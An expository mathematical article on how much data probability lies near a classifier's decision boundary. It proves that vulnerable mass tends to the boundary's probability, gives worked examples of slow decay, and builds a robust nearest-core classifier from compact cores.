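# The Probability Mass Near a Classifier's Decision Boundary and What It Certifies About Robustness

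## Classifiers, decision boundaries and vulnerable inputs

A classifier is a rule that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "dog" or "cat" for a photograph. Many classifiers are neural networks that have learned the rule from labelled examples. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, often too small for a person to notice, that makes the classifier assign it to a different class. *On The Existence of The Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2021) gives the example of a dog picture that a network could label as a hand-blower after a slight alteration. Early work concerned images. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) lists later attacks on systems that recognize traffic signs, recognize speakers or classify text by sentiment.

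A classifier's decision boundary is the set of points where its predicted class changes. An attacker who can change an input only slightly can succeed only if the input is near this boundary. If data rarely falls there, a random input is rarely vulnerable, whatever method the attacker uses. The probability that an input falls near the boundary therefore measures how vulnerable the classifier is, and a proven upper bound on that probability is a guarantee. It can be called a population certificate because it applies to a random input rather than a particular one. The probability depends on the geometry of the boundary and on how the data is distributed around it.

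### The basic objects

The input space X is the set of all inputs that the classifier could receive. Usually X is d-dimensional space R^d. For example, a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers, and so a point in R^784. A classifier f with k classes divides X into k regions A_1, …, A_k, where A_i contains the inputs that f assigns to class i. The regions do not overlap and together they fill X, so specifying the regions is equivalent to specifying f. *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (Bungert, García Trillos and Murray, 2022) represents a two-class classifier as a set A, with label 1 inside A and label 0 outside.

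The data measure μ is the probability distribution of the inputs, so μ(S) is the probability that a random input lands in the set S. Each region has to be measurable, because a probability measure need not be defined on every set. Measurable here means Borel, so the region can be built from open sets by taking complements and countable unions, repeated as often as needed.

The decision boundary D is the set of points z such that every ball around z, however small, contains inputs of at least two classes. Each point of D still has a predicted class, like any other point.

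Now fix a norm ‖·‖ to measure the size of a change (Euclidean length, say, or the largest change to any one coordinate) and a perturbation radius r. The attacker may replace x with any x′ in X such that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r. The vulnerable set is

V_r = {x in X : some x′ in X has ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r and f(x′) ≠ f(x)},

and the vulnerable mass is its probability, μ(V_r). The inputs outside V_r are exactly those for which a pointwise certificate, a proof that the prediction stays constant within radius r of one given input, could exist.

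The same quantity has several names. Lange and Vasilyan (2025) call it boundary volume in *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*. Zhang, Peng and Yang call it boundary susceptibility probability, and Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) call it prediction-change risk in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*.

Five words from topology and measure theory come up constantly:

- A set is *open* if each of its points has a little room on every side that also belongs to the set. The interval (0, 1), without its endpoints, is open.
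- A set is *closed* if it contains every point that its members come arbitrarily close to. The interval [0, 1], with its endpoints, is closed. So is D, for any classifier: if points of D come arbitrarily close to z, then every ball around z contains a smaller ball around a point of D, and hence inputs of two classes.
- A set in R^d is *compact* if it is closed and also fits inside some ball. [0, 1] is compact. [0, ∞) is closed but runs off to infinity, so it is not. (Compact sets earn their keep through inner regularity, the fact that a compact set inside a region can hold nearly all of the region's probability.)
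- A set is *convex* if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. A disc is convex and a ring is not, since some segments cross the hole.
- A set has *measure zero* if its probability is zero. Under a normal distribution the single point 0 has measure zero. This depends on μ: if half of the data sits exactly at 0, the same point has measure 1/2. A decision boundary of measure zero is a null boundary.

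### How the vulnerable set relates to the tube

The tube of radius r is the set of all points within distance r of D. Here dist(x, D) is the distance from x to the nearest point of D, or infinity if D is empty. It is tempting to treat V_r and the tube as the same set, and in R^d they almost are. For any norm and any r > 0,

{x : dist(x, D) < r} ⊆ V_r ⊆ {x : dist(x, D) ≤ r}.

*Points closer than r to D are vulnerable.* Suppose dist(x, D) < r. Then some z in D has ‖x − z‖ < r. Let δ = r − ‖x − z‖ > 0. Since z is in D, the ball of radius δ around z contains inputs of at least two classes, so it contains some x′ with f(x′) ≠ f(x). By the triangle inequality, ‖x − x′‖ < ‖x − z‖ + δ = r, so x is in V_r.

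*Vulnerable points are within r of D.* Suppose x is in V_r, and let x′ be an input of another class with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r. Let x(t) = (1 − t)x + tx′ for 0 ≤ t ≤ 1, let t* be the supremum of the t for which x(t) has class f(x), and put z = x(t*). Inputs of class f(x) lie arbitrarily close to z because t* is a supremum. Inputs of other classes do too, because if t* < 1, every later point on the segment has another class, and if t* = 1, then z = x′. So z is in D, and its distance from x is t*‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r.

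Only the proof that vulnerable points lie within r of D uses the segment from x to x′. The segment stays inside X, so the class changes at an actual input, and no point on it is further from x than x′ is. The proof therefore works in any convex input space, such as R^d or the cube [0, 1]^d that Zhang, Peng and Yang use. The proof that points closer than r to D are vulnerable needs only the triangle inequality, so it holds in every metric space.

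Points at distance exactly r may or may not belong to V_r, but they usually carry no probability. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, prove that in R^d the points at distance exactly r from a given set have zero volume, for any norm. If μ has a density, V_r and the tube therefore have the same probability. Without a density, their probabilities can differ, but only at countably many radii, because the shells of points at distance exactly r do not overlap for different r and their probabilities add up to at most 1.

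Gaps in the input space are a more serious problem. Let X consist of the two half-lines (−∞, −1] and [1, ∞), and let f separate negative from positive inputs. No point of X has inputs of both classes arbitrarily close to it, so D and every tube are empty. Yet an attacker with r = 2 can move −1 to 1. If half of the data is at −1 and half at 1, the vulnerable mass at r = 2 is 1, but a bound based on the tube would put it at 0.

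A gap in the data alone does not break the inclusions. Bungert and colleagues consider the same two data points with X the whole real line. With the threshold at 0 and 0 itself in the positive class, the decision boundary is D = {0}, even though no data falls there. The inclusions hold, and the vulnerable mass is 0 for r < 1 and 1 for r > 1. At r = 1, one of the exceptional radii, it is 1/2, because −1 can reach the positive class at 0 but 1 cannot reach a negative number. The vulnerable mass depends on where the attacker may go, and an attacker who has to stay on the two data points cannot change the class of either one at any radius below 2.

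A classifier on discrete inputs can have vulnerable inputs even though its decision boundary is empty. Diochnos and colleagues study strings of n bits under Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two strings differ. A ball of radius 1/2 contains only its centre, so every classifier on this space has an empty decision boundary. For the majority vote of three bits, one flip can change the outcome for every string except 000 and 111, so under the uniform distribution the vulnerable mass at r = 1 is 6/8, or 75%. Text is also discrete, and so are digital images, since stored pixel values are whole numbers. But a neural network that classifies images also accepts the values in between, so one can take X to be R^d. This gives the attacker extra options, so an upper bound on the vulnerable mass in R^d still covers an attacker who has to produce a valid image file.

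### The one-dimensional case

Suppose the input x has a standard normal distribution, and f assigns class 1 to x ≥ 0 and class 0 to x < 0. The boundary is the point 0. A negative input is vulnerable if a change of at most r can move it to 0, which means x ≥ −r. A non-negative input is vulnerable if such a change can make it negative, which means x < r. So V_r = [−r, r), which contains −r but not r, although both are at distance r from the boundary. Neither inclusion above is an equality in general.

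With Φ(t) for the probability that a standard normal number is at most t, the vulnerable mass is

μ(V_r) = Φ(r) − Φ(−r) = 2Φ(r) − 1.

| Perturbation radius r | Vulnerable mass |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 8.0% |
| 0.5 | 38.3% |
| 1 | 68.3% |

For small r this is approximately 0.8r, the tube's width, 2r, times the normal density at 0, about 0.399. The boundary has probability zero, but that alone does not make the vulnerable mass zero at any positive radius.

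Moving the threshold changes the vulnerable mass even though the boundary keeps its shape. With the threshold at 2, the vulnerable mass at r = 0.1 is Φ(2.1) − Φ(1.9), about 1.1%, because less data lies near 2. Adding dimensions changes nothing in this example. If the data is standard normal in R^d and a flat hyperplane through the origin separates the classes, the Euclidean distance from a random input to the hyperplane is the absolute value of a single standard normal number, so the table still holds. For a wide family of bell-shaped distributions, a classifier with a flat boundary has vulnerable mass at most proportional to r, and Lange and Vasilyan use this more general result as their benchmark.

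### Vulnerable mass and error

Correct labels have played no part so far. Let Y be the correct label of a random input X. The ordinary error is the probability that f(X) ≠ Y. The robust error at radius r is the probability that some x′ within r of X has f(x′) ≠ Y, so that the attacker can produce a wrong answer. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split it in two:

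robust error = ordinary error + P(f(X) = Y and X is in V_r).

The proof has two cases. If f is already wrong at X, the attacker can leave X unchanged, so the input counts towards both errors. If f is right at X, then f(X) = Y, so the attacker can find a prediction different from Y exactly when X is in V_r.

The 2019 paper calls the last term the boundary error and describes it as the probability that an input is correctly classified and lies in a neighbourhood of the decision boundary. It defines that neighbourhood as the set of inputs for which a perturbation of size at most r can bring the classifier's score to zero or reverse its sign. This set is V_r, up to ties at score zero. Its definition doesn't use distance to the boundary, but the inclusions proved above justify calling it a neighbourhood.

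Vulnerable mass itself counts wrongly classified inputs as well. This makes it larger than the boundary error, but it also means that it depends only on f and μ, so one can study it without any labels. The loss is small. Every vulnerable input counts towards the robust error, whether f is right there or not, and hence

max(ordinary error, μ(V_r)) ≤ robust error ≤ ordinary error + μ(V_r).

If the threshold is at 0, the data are normal, and the label disagrees with the sign of the input for a random tenth of inputs, the ordinary error is 10%. At r = 0.1 the boundary error is 0.9 × 8.0%, or about 7.2%, so the robust error is 17.2%, which is within the inequality's bounds of 10% and 18%. Zhang, Peng and Yang prove a similar comparison after subtracting the error of the best possible classifier from both the ordinary and the robust error. The remaining robust error is at least half the sum of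 the remaining ordinary error and the vulnerable mass, and at most the full sum.

A bound on vulnerable mass is useful only alongside a bound on ordinary error. A constant classifier, which gives every input the same class, has no boundary and so no vulnerable inputs at any radius, however inaccurate it is. Zhang, Xing and colleagues give an example in which the data are uniform on [0, 1] and the correct label alternates between 0 and 1 in strips of width r. The classifier that follows the labels has ordinary error 0, but its robust error is 1 because a perturbation of size r can move any input into a neighbouring strip. The constant classifier has a lower robust error, 1/2, but its ordinary error is also 1/2.

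A change of prediction is not always a mistake. If the true threshold is 0, moving 0.05 to −0.05 changes the correct label, so a classifier that changes its prediction accordingly is still correct. Diochnos and colleagues sort the definitions of a successful attack by whether they compare the new prediction f(x′) with the old prediction f(x), the correct label of x, or the correct label of x′. For a classifier that is right everywhere, with threshold 0 and normal data, the attacker's success rate at r = 0.1 is 8% under the first two definitions and zero under the third, which they recommend. All the definitions agree if f is right on the original inputs and no permitted perturbation changes the correct label. The assumption about labels is reasonable for invisible changes to a photograph, but not for large r.

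### Does the vulnerable set have a probability?

The expression μ(V_r) makes sense only if V_r is measurable, and V_r can fail to be Borel even when the class regions are Borel. Pydi and Jog give an example in R^3. They use the classical fact that a Borel set S inside the square [−r, r]² can have a non-Borel projection onto the first axis. They take such an S, map the square onto a half-cylinder of radius r by sending (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, x₂, √(r² − x₂²)), and let A be the image of S. Each point of A is at distance exactly r from one point of the cylinder's axis and farther than r from the rest of the axis, so a point of the axis is within r of A exactly when it belongs to the projection of S. If A has one class and everything else has another, the vulnerable points on the axis are exactly this projection. Since the projection is not Borel, V_r is not Borel either.

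The probability of V_r is well defined if V_r is universally measurable, which is a slightly weaker condition than being Borel. The pairs (x, x′) with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r and f(x) ≠ f(x′) form a Borel set in the space of all pairs, and V_r is the projection of that set onto the first coordinate. Awasthi and colleagues use the theorem that such projections are universally measurable. This means that for every probability distribution μ there are Borel sets B and B′ such that B ⊆ V_r ⊆ B′ and μ(B) = μ(B′), and μ(V_r) is defined as this common value. The extended version of their paper corrects a measurability claim that the original made for general metric spaces.

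The theorem is often unnecessary. If μ has a density on R^d, V_r lies between an open set and a closed set that differ by zero volume, so it has the same probability as both. Bungert and colleagues and Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, let the attacker move an input by strictly less than r. In R^d the vulnerable set is then exactly {x : dist(x, D) < r}, which is open and therefore Borel.

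For ordinary neural networks, V_r is measurable even when the attacker may move the full distance r. Such a network computes a continuous score for each class and picks the highest, with a fixed rule for ties, so each region is a countable union of compact sets. The points within r of a compact set also form a compact set, so V_r is Borel. The half-cylinder matters for theorems about every possible classifier, but training is unlikely to produce one.

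## Why vulnerable mass vanishes when the boundary has measure zero

For a classifier with its threshold at 0 and normally distributed data, vulnerable mass tends to zero as r does. The same is true of every classifier whose boundary has probability zero, however complicated the boundary is. If the boundary has positive probability, vulnerable mass never falls below that probability.

### The theorem

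*Theorem.* Let X be R^d or the cube [0, 1]^d, and let μ be a probability measure on X. For every classifier, μ(V_r) tends to μ(D) as r tends to 0. So the vulnerable mass tends to zero if and only if μ(D) = 0.

*Proof.* Let T_r be the tube {x : dist(x, D) ≤ r}. The inclusions proved earlier give V_r ⊆ T_r, and also D ⊆ V_r, since each point of D is at distance 0 < r from D. Hence μ(D) ≤ μ(V_r) ≤ μ(T_r), so it is enough to show that μ(T_r) tends to μ(D).

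The tubes shrink as r falls. If a point belongs to all of them, its distance from D is 0, and since D is closed, the point is in D. The intersection of the tubes T_1, T_{1/2}, T_{1/3}, … is therefore D.

The remaining step is a general fact called continuity from above: the probabilities of shrinking sets tend to the probability of their intersection. Let L_n be the layer of points that are in T_{1/n} but not in T_{1/(n+1)}. The tube T_{1/n} consists of D and the layers L_n, L_{n+1}, …, none of which overlap, so

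μ(T_{1/n}) = μ(D) + μ(L_n) + μ(L_{n+1}) + ….

The probabilities of all the layers add up to at most 1. The part of that sum from L_n onwards must then tend to 0 as n grows, which leaves μ(D). Radii between 1/(n+1) and 1/n cause no trouble, because μ(T_r) only falls as r falls. ∎

The proof would fail if D were not closed. For example, the rational numbers between 0 and 1 have total length zero, but they come arbitrarily close to every number in [0, 1] (*Mathematical Analysis Volume II*, 2023), so a tube of any positive radius around them contains all of [0, 1].

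Gaps in the input space can leave some vulnerable inputs outside the tube when the radius is large, but they do not affect the limit. In any metric space, an input is in V_r for every r > 0 if and only if inputs of another class come arbitrarily close to it, that is, when it is in D. The sets V_r therefore shrink to D as r goes to 0, and the layer argument applies to them directly.

### What compactness adds

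D can be unbounded. The proof requires the layers to have a finite total measure, which they always do under a probability measure. The same argument can fail for volume, because R^d has infinite volume. For example, the horizontal axis in the plane has area zero, but its tube is a strip of width 2r, which has infinite area for every r > 0. Bounding vulnerable mass by the largest value of the density times the volume of the tube therefore gives an infinite bound for this strip, although its probability under standard normal data is only 2Φ(r) − 1.

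If D is compact, each tube fits inside a ball and has finite volume, so the layer argument works for volume too. Cuevas, Fraiman and Pateiro-López (2011), in *On statistical properties of sets fulfilling rolling-type conditions*, assume compactness when studying how to estimate a region from random points. If the estimated region and its edge both converge to the true ones, the points on which the two regions disagree lie in ever thinner tubes around the true edge. The measure of these points therefore tends to zero if the true edge has measure zero.

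Compactness also gives inputs a shared safety distance. If K is a compact set of inputs that does not meet D, then dist(x, D) is continuous and positive on K, so it has a minimum ρ > 0 there, and no input in K is vulnerable at any radius below ρ. A closed but unbounded set may have no such distance. Suppose the horizontal axis separates two classes in the plane, and all the data lie on the curve y = 1/x with x ≥ 1. The curve never meets the axis, but its height falls towards zero. If the probability that x exceeds t is 1/t for t ≥ 1, the vulnerable mass at any positive radius r ≤ 1 is r. This mass tends to zero with r, as the theorem requires, but it is positive at every positive radius.

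### Which boundaries are null

If μ has a density, every set of zero volume has probability zero, so it is enough to show that D has zero volume, which depends only on the classifier. Each point of D is on the edge of at least two class regions, because there are finitely many classes and at least two of them have inputs arbitrarily close to the point. It is therefore enough to check that the edges of all but one of the regions have zero volume.

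A lemma of Awasthi and colleagues shows that the edge of a region has zero volume if every point s on it is also on the edge of some open convex set C inside the region. This covers convex regions and many others. To prove the lemma, pick d points of C that form a simplex together with s (a triangle in the plane, a tetrahedron in space). Since C is convex, shrinking the simplex towards s keeps its interior inside C. So C fills at least some fixed fraction c > 0 of every small enough ball around s (up to a quarter at the corner of a square). No point of C is on the region's edge, so the edge fills at most a fraction 1 − c of each such ball. But by Lebesgue's density theorem, a set of positive volume fills nearly all of every small enough ball around almost all of its points, so the edge must have zero volume.

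If a convex region has a nonempty interior, we can take C to be that interior. Otherwise, the region lies in a hyperplane, so it and its boundary have zero volume.

The ε-expansion of a set A consists of all points within distance ε of A. For example, if a rule raises an alarm for every input within ε of a known attack, its alarm region is the ε-expansion of the set of known attacks. Every point on the edge of an expansion lies on the surface of a ball of radius ε whose interior is inside the expansion. Balls are convex, so the lemma applies for any A. The edge can still be very rough. *ε-neighbourhoods in the Plane with a Nowhere-smooth Boundary* (2025) constructs a set in the plane with an expansion whose edge has no smooth points.

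The lemma also applies to at least one classifier with the lowest possible robust error at radius ε. Awasthi and colleagues prove that, for two classes and data with a density, some classifier attains this minimum and has a positive region that is a union of closed balls of radius ε. Its boundary therefore has measure zero.

A ReLU network consists of units that output either 0 or a weighted sum of their inputs plus a constant, whichever is larger. The first layer's units divide the input space into cells along hyperplanes. Within a cell, the layer's outputs are affine functions of the input (linear plus a constant), so each unit of the next layer either divides the cell along another hyperplane or leaves it whole. *Toric geometry of ReLU neural networks* (2025) defines the cells layer by layer in this way. After the last layer, there are finitely many polyhedra, and each class score is affine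 on each of them.

Within a cell, two scores can tie on a piece of a hyperplane, nowhere, or everywhere. The proof of a theorem on such ties in *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) allows for all three cases. If the scores tie everywhere, a fixed tie-breaking rule ranks the same class higher throughout the cell, so the tie creates no boundary inside it. D therefore lies in finitely many hyperplanes and has zero volume. The tie set can be much larger than D. For example, if the score is max(0, x) and the network predicts class 1 when the score is positive, the score is 0 for half of standard normal data, but D is the single point 0.

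A function is analytic if it equals its Taylor series near every point. Networks that use smooth units such as the hyperbolic tangent have analytic scores. Let g be the difference between two scores. If g is zero everywhere, the tie rule decides between the two classes in the same way for every input. Otherwise the set where g = 0 has zero volume, and *The Zero Set of a Real Analytic Function* (Mityagin, 2015) gives a short proof. At any zero w of g, a partial derivative of some order is non-zero, since otherwise g would be zero everywhere. So some function h, either g or one of its partial derivatives, is zero at w but has a non-zero gradient there. Near w, the zeros of h form a smooth surface of dimension d − 1, which has zero volume. Because g has only countably many partial derivatives, its zeros lie in a countable union of zero-volume sets, which also has zero volume.

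*The probability of entanglement* (2007) proves the same result by slicing space into parallel lines. Near any point, the lines can be chosen so that g has only isolated zeros on each one. The zero set near that point then has zero length on every line, so it has zero volume. The result can fail for scores that are only infinitely differentiable, because every closed set, even one of positive volume, is the zero set of some infinitely differentiable function.

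### When the data lies on the boundary

If the data distribution has no density, even a flat boundary can have positive probability. Suppose a rule flags an image as damaged if its top-left pixel is brighter than 0. Both regions are convex, and the boundary is the hyperplane on which that pixel equals 0. If the pixel is black in 90% of images, then μ(D) = 0.9, and the vulnerable mass is at least 90% at every radius, because an attacker can change the label of any of those images by brightening that pixel slightly.

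The data can also lie on a curve or surface that coincides with the boundary. If the data is spread evenly around a circle, every straight line meets the circle in at most two points, so every linear classifier's boundary has measure zero. But a classifier that separates the inside of that circle from the outside has all of the data on its boundary. If the data is instead spread along a line, every circular boundary has measure zero, but a linear classifier whose boundary is that line has all of the data on it. *On uniform continuity of convex bodies with respect to measures* (Plichko, 2012) constructs data measures of both kinds in much more general spaces.

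If the boundary has positive probability, a small shift of the threshold usually makes it null. Suppose a classifier compares a continuous score with a threshold t. Its boundary lies in the set where the score equals t. The sets for different t do not overlap, so for each n, at most n of them can have probability 1/n or more. Only countably many can then have positive probability, so all but countably many thresholds give a null boundary, whatever the data distribution. *Portmanteau theorem for unbounded measures* contains a version of this argument for measures that may be infinite. *Approximations in Besov Spaces and Jump Detection of Besov Functions* (2024) uses a similar count, with distances in place of scores, to show that every compact set lies inside a compact set with a null boundary.

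The repair has little practical value. If the rule for damaged images uses a threshold of 0.001 and no image has exactly that pixel value, the boundary has measure zero, but the 90% of images with a black pixel are still vulnerable at any r > 0.001.

### How slowly vulnerable mass can vanish

The theorem gives no bound on how small r has to be. Let the data be uniform on [0, 1], and let f(x) = 1 if x > 0 and sin(π/x) > 0, and f(x) = 0 otherwise. The class changes at 1, 1/2, 1/3, … and these points accumulate at 0, so D consists of 0 and all the points 1/n. D is countable and therefore has measure zero.

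The gap between 1/(n+1) and 1/n has length 1/(n(n+1)). If a gap is longer than 2r, the tube takes up a length r at each end, or 2r in all. If it is shorter, the tube fills it. Let N be the number of gaps longer than 2r, which is about 1/√(2r). The shorter gaps fill the interval from 0 to 1/(N+1), so

μ(V_r) = 2rN + 1/(N+1) ≈ √(2r) + √(2r) = 2√(2r).

For r = 0.0001, N is 70 and the vulnerable mass is 0.0140 + 0.0141, or 2.8%. A single threshold at 1/2 would give 0.02%.

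The general formula appears in *An Overview of Complex Fractal Dimensions* (2018). If the j-th longest gap has length close to L·j^(−1/q) for large j, with 0 < q < 1, the length of the tube inside the gaps is close to

(2^(1−q)/(1−q)) · L^q · r^(1−q)

for small r. The points 1/n have L = 1 and q = 1/2, which gives 2√(2r) again. For the points n^(−a), the gaps are close to a·n^(−(a+1)), so the vulnerable mass shrinks like r^(a/(a+1)). The smaller a is, the more slowly the points approach 0 and the more slowly the mass vanishes. Replacing sin(π/x) by sin(π/x⁴) puts the boundary points at n^(−1/4), so the mass shrinks only like the fifth root of r.

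| r | One threshold at 1/2 | Boundary points 1/n | Boundary points n^(−1/4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2% | 26% | 73% |
| 0.0001 | 0.02% | 2.8% | 30% |
| 0.000001 | 0.0002% | 0.28% | 12% |

Vulnerable mass can vanish arbitrarily slowly, so no single rate holds for all boundaries of measure zero. Let inputs be uniform on (0, 1], and let g(r) be any function that tends to 0 with r. Divide (0, 1] into intervals I_1, I_2, … of lengths 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, ordered from 1 towards 0. In each I_k, place evenly spaced boundary points at most s_k apart, with the class changing at each point. The boundary is countable, so it has measure zero, and the tube contains all of I_k when r ≥ s_k/2. Choose the spacings s_k to decrease to 0, with each s_k small enough that g(r) ≤ 2^(−(k+1)) for every r ≤ s_k/2. If r is between s_{k+1}/2 and s_k/2, the tube contains I_{k+1}, so the vulnerable mass is at least 2^(−(k+1))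 ≥ g(r).

These examples need infinitely many boundary points. A ReLU network with one input has only finitely many. If m of them lie in [0, 1], the vulnerable mass under uniform data is at most 2rm, ignoring any boundary points just outside the interval, though m can be very large.

### No single radius works for all classifiers

Every classifier with a null boundary has a radius at which its vulnerable mass is below, say, 1%, but no single radius works for all of them. For example, a classifier might divide [0, 1] into stripes of alternating classes, each of width w except the two end stripes, which have width w/2. The boundary is a finite set of points, but every input is within w/2 of it, so every input is vulnerable once r > w/2. At smaller radii, the vulnerable mass is 2r/w. For any r > 0, stripes with w < 2r therefore give a classifier with a null boundary and vulnerable mass 1.

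A small network can produce very thin stripes. The function that rises from 0 to 1 on [0, 1/2] and falls back to 0 on [1/2, 1] needs only two ReLU units. Applying it ten times takes ten layers of two units each and produces a zigzag with 1,024 straight pieces, each crossing the height 1/2 once. If the network predicts class 1 when the output is above 1/2, the stripes have width 1/1024 (half that at the two ends), and every input in [0, 1] is vulnerable at r = 0.0005. More generally, *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (2026) cites work on how the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of layers when every hidden layer is wider than the input dimension.

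When a classifier depends on many coordinates, its boundary can be close to most of the data even without thin stripes. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) mentions the classifier that predicts the sign of a product x₁x₂⋯x_m. An input is vulnerable if at least one of the m coordinates is within r of 0, so under standard normal data the vulnerable mass is 1 − (2 − 2Φ(r))^m. At r = 0.01 this is 0.8% for one coordinate, 55% for 100 and 99.97% for 1,000. The boundary has measure zero for every m, because a polynomial is analytic.

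Lange and colleagues also consider a classifier that assigns class 1 only to a thin band between two parallel hyperplanes. If the band is 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.001 and the data is standard normal, this classifier agrees with the constant classifier 0 on 99.96% of inputs. But at r = 0.1 its vulnerable mass is 8.0%, while the constant classifier's is zero. A classifier can therefore agree with a robust one on almost all inputs without being robust itself.

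When the data has no density, there may be no single radius r that keeps the vulnerable mass small for every disc, even though discs are convex and have smooth edges. Plichko shows this by following Flemming Topsøe's suggestion to put all the data on a line. Let the data be standard normal along the horizontal axis, and let class 1 be a disc of radius R that touches the axis at 0. The boundary contains only one point of the axis, so it has measure zero. The distance from (x, 0) to the disc is √(x² + R²) − R, or about x²/(2R). With R = 200 and r = 0.01, every input with |x| < 2 is vulnerable, which is about 95% of the data. For fixed r, the vulnerable mass tends to 1 as R grows, because a larger disc curves away from the axis more slowly.

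If the data have a density in R^d, then for every δ > 0 there is a single radius r at which every two-class classifier with a convex positive region has vulnerable mass below δ. Cuevas and colleagues note an equivalent property of convex sets, which follows from a 1967 theorem of Billingsley and Topsøe. They extend it to closed regions that lie inside a fixed bounded set and have *reach* at least some fixed ρ > 0, meaning that every point closer than ρ to the region has a unique nearest point in it. Such regions can have holes and notches, but not arbitrarily narrow ones. If the classes alternate in stripes of width w, the reach is only w/2, because a point midway between two stripes of the same class is equally close to both.

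Lange and colleagues instead put the requirement into the definition of the class. For a fixed K, they consider all classifiers with μ(V_r) ≤ Kr at every r > 0. Every classifier in the class then has vulnerable mass at most δ whenever r ≤ δ/K. Under uniform data, stripes of width w satisfy this condition only if K is at least about 2/w, so a fixed K rules out stripes thinner than about 2/K.

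## Compact cores and inner regularity

If a decision boundary has positive probability, the classifier's vulnerable mass never falls below that probability. But for any such classifier on R^d and any η > 0, there is another classifier that agrees with it and is robust at some fixed positive radius on all but a fraction η of the data. The construction starts by choosing a compact core inside each class region, which is a compact set that holds nearly all of the region's probability. Such cores exist because probability measures on R^d are inner regular.

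### Inner regularity

A measure μ is inner regular if, for every Borel set A and every ε > 0, A contains a compact set K with μ(A \ K) ≤ ε, where A \ K is the part of A outside K. Suppose μ is uniform on [0, 1]. The open interval (0, 1) is not compact, but it contains the compact interval [0.001, 0.999], which has probability 99.8%. The irrational numbers in [0, 1] contain no interval, but they do contain a compact set of probability at least 1 − ε. If we list the rational numbers in [0, 1] as q_1, q_2, … and remove an open interval of length ε/2^j around each q_j, the removed intervals have total length at most ε, and the remaining set is closed, bounded and free of rationals.

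Every finite Borel measure on R^d is inner regular. The same holds on any metric space that is separable (some countable set comes arbitrarily close to every point) and complete (every sequence whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit in the space). In such a space, a set is compact if every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a point of the set. Cohn's *Measure Theory* (2013) gives a full proof, and *Inner regularity of finite measures* in Mathlib, a library for the proof checker Lean, contains a machine-checked one.

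The proof first approximates A by closed sets. A set A is good if for every ε > 0 there are a closed set F and an open set U with F ⊆ A ⊆ U and μ(U \ F) ≤ ε. Closed sets are good because the open sets of points at distance less than 1/n from a closed set shrink to it as n grows. The complement of a good set is good because the complements of U and F can serve as its closed and open sets. A countable union of good sets is also good, as we can take the union of all the open sets and the union of a large enough finite number of the closed sets. So all Borel sets are good.

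We still need to replace F with a compact set. In R^d, intersecting F with a large closed ball is enough. In a general complete separable space, for each n, finitely many closed balls of radius 1/n contain all but at most ε/2^n of the probability. The points that, for every n, lie in at least one of the chosen balls of radius 1/n form a compact set that misses at most ε of the probability. Intersecting this set with F gives the required compact set.

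The result can fail if the space is not complete. An exercise in Cohn uses a subset X of the line that is not Lebesgue measurable, with the measure that X inherits from length. Every compact subset of X is also compact in the line, and its length is less than the measure of X by at least a fixed amount.

### Cores inside the interiors

The interior int A_i of a class region A_i is the set of points with a ball around them inside A_i. Every point outside D has a ball around it with inputs of only one class, so the interiors together contain everything outside D. Their total probability is 1 − μ(D). For a classifier f with k classes and any η > 0, each interior contains a compact core K_i with μ(int A_i \ K_i) ≤ η/k. The union of these cores is compact and does not meet D, so its inputs share a safety distance ρ > 0. For any r < ρ, no input in a core is vulnerable at radius r, so μ(V_r) ≤ μ(D)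 + η.

This bound also follows from the limit theorem for null boundaries, whose proof does not need inner regularity. Compact cores also give a specific set of inputs that share a safe radius. In the earlier example, the data lie on the curve y = 1/x, which comes arbitrarily close to a boundary along the horizontal axis. The part with x ≤ 100 is a compact core that leaves out 1% of the data, and every point in the core is at least 0.01 from the axis.

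### The nearest-core classifier

When D has positive probability, the interiors contain too little of the data. But inner regularity applies to every Borel set, so the regions themselves have compact cores regardless of their boundaries.

1. In each region A_i, choose a compact set K_i with μ(A_i \ K_i) ≤ η/k.
2. The regions do not overlap, so neither do the cores, and because the cores are compact, any two of them are a positive distance apart. Let δ be the smallest of these distances.
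3. Define a new classifier g that assigns each input to the class of the nearest core, with a fixed rule for ties.
4. Take x in K_i and r < δ/2, and suppose ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r. Then x′ is within r of K_i, but its distance from any other core is at least δ − r, which is more than r. So g(x′) = i = f(x).

The classifier g agrees with f on the cores, which hold at least 1 − η of the probability, and its vulnerable mass is at most η at every radius below δ/2. (If only one core is non-empty, g is constant and has no vulnerable inputs.)

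This population certificate covers g and not f, so it doesn't protect someone who keeps using f. The classifier f can assign other classes to inputs arbitrarily close to a point in K_i, as long as those inputs lie outside the cores. The nearest-core rule assigns these nearby inputs to class i.

No other rule can improve on the radius δ/2 for the same cores in R^d. The midpoint between the two closest points of different cores is δ/2 from both, so a rule robust at both points at that radius would have to give the midpoint two classes. Pydi and Jog note that, for a similar reason, the robust error at radius r can be zero only if the supports of the two classes are at least 2r apart.

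Robustness depends on where the boundary falls between the cores. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2020) gives an example in which half of the data is uniform on [0, 1/4) with a positive label and half is uniform on (1/2, 1] with a negative label. A histogram classifier, which splits the line into cells and takes a majority vote in each, can assign the empty cell between the two classes to the negative class. It then makes no errors on the data, but 20% of inputs are vulnerable at r = 0.1 because the boundary touches the positive data. The nearest-core rule puts the boundary at 3/8, and no input is vulnerable at any radius below 1/8.

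Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) prove in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that if the classes are at least 2r apart, predicting the class with the nearest support is both accurate and robust at radius r. The inner regularity argument doesn't need this separation, but its guarantee excludes a fraction η of the data, and the radius may be tiny.

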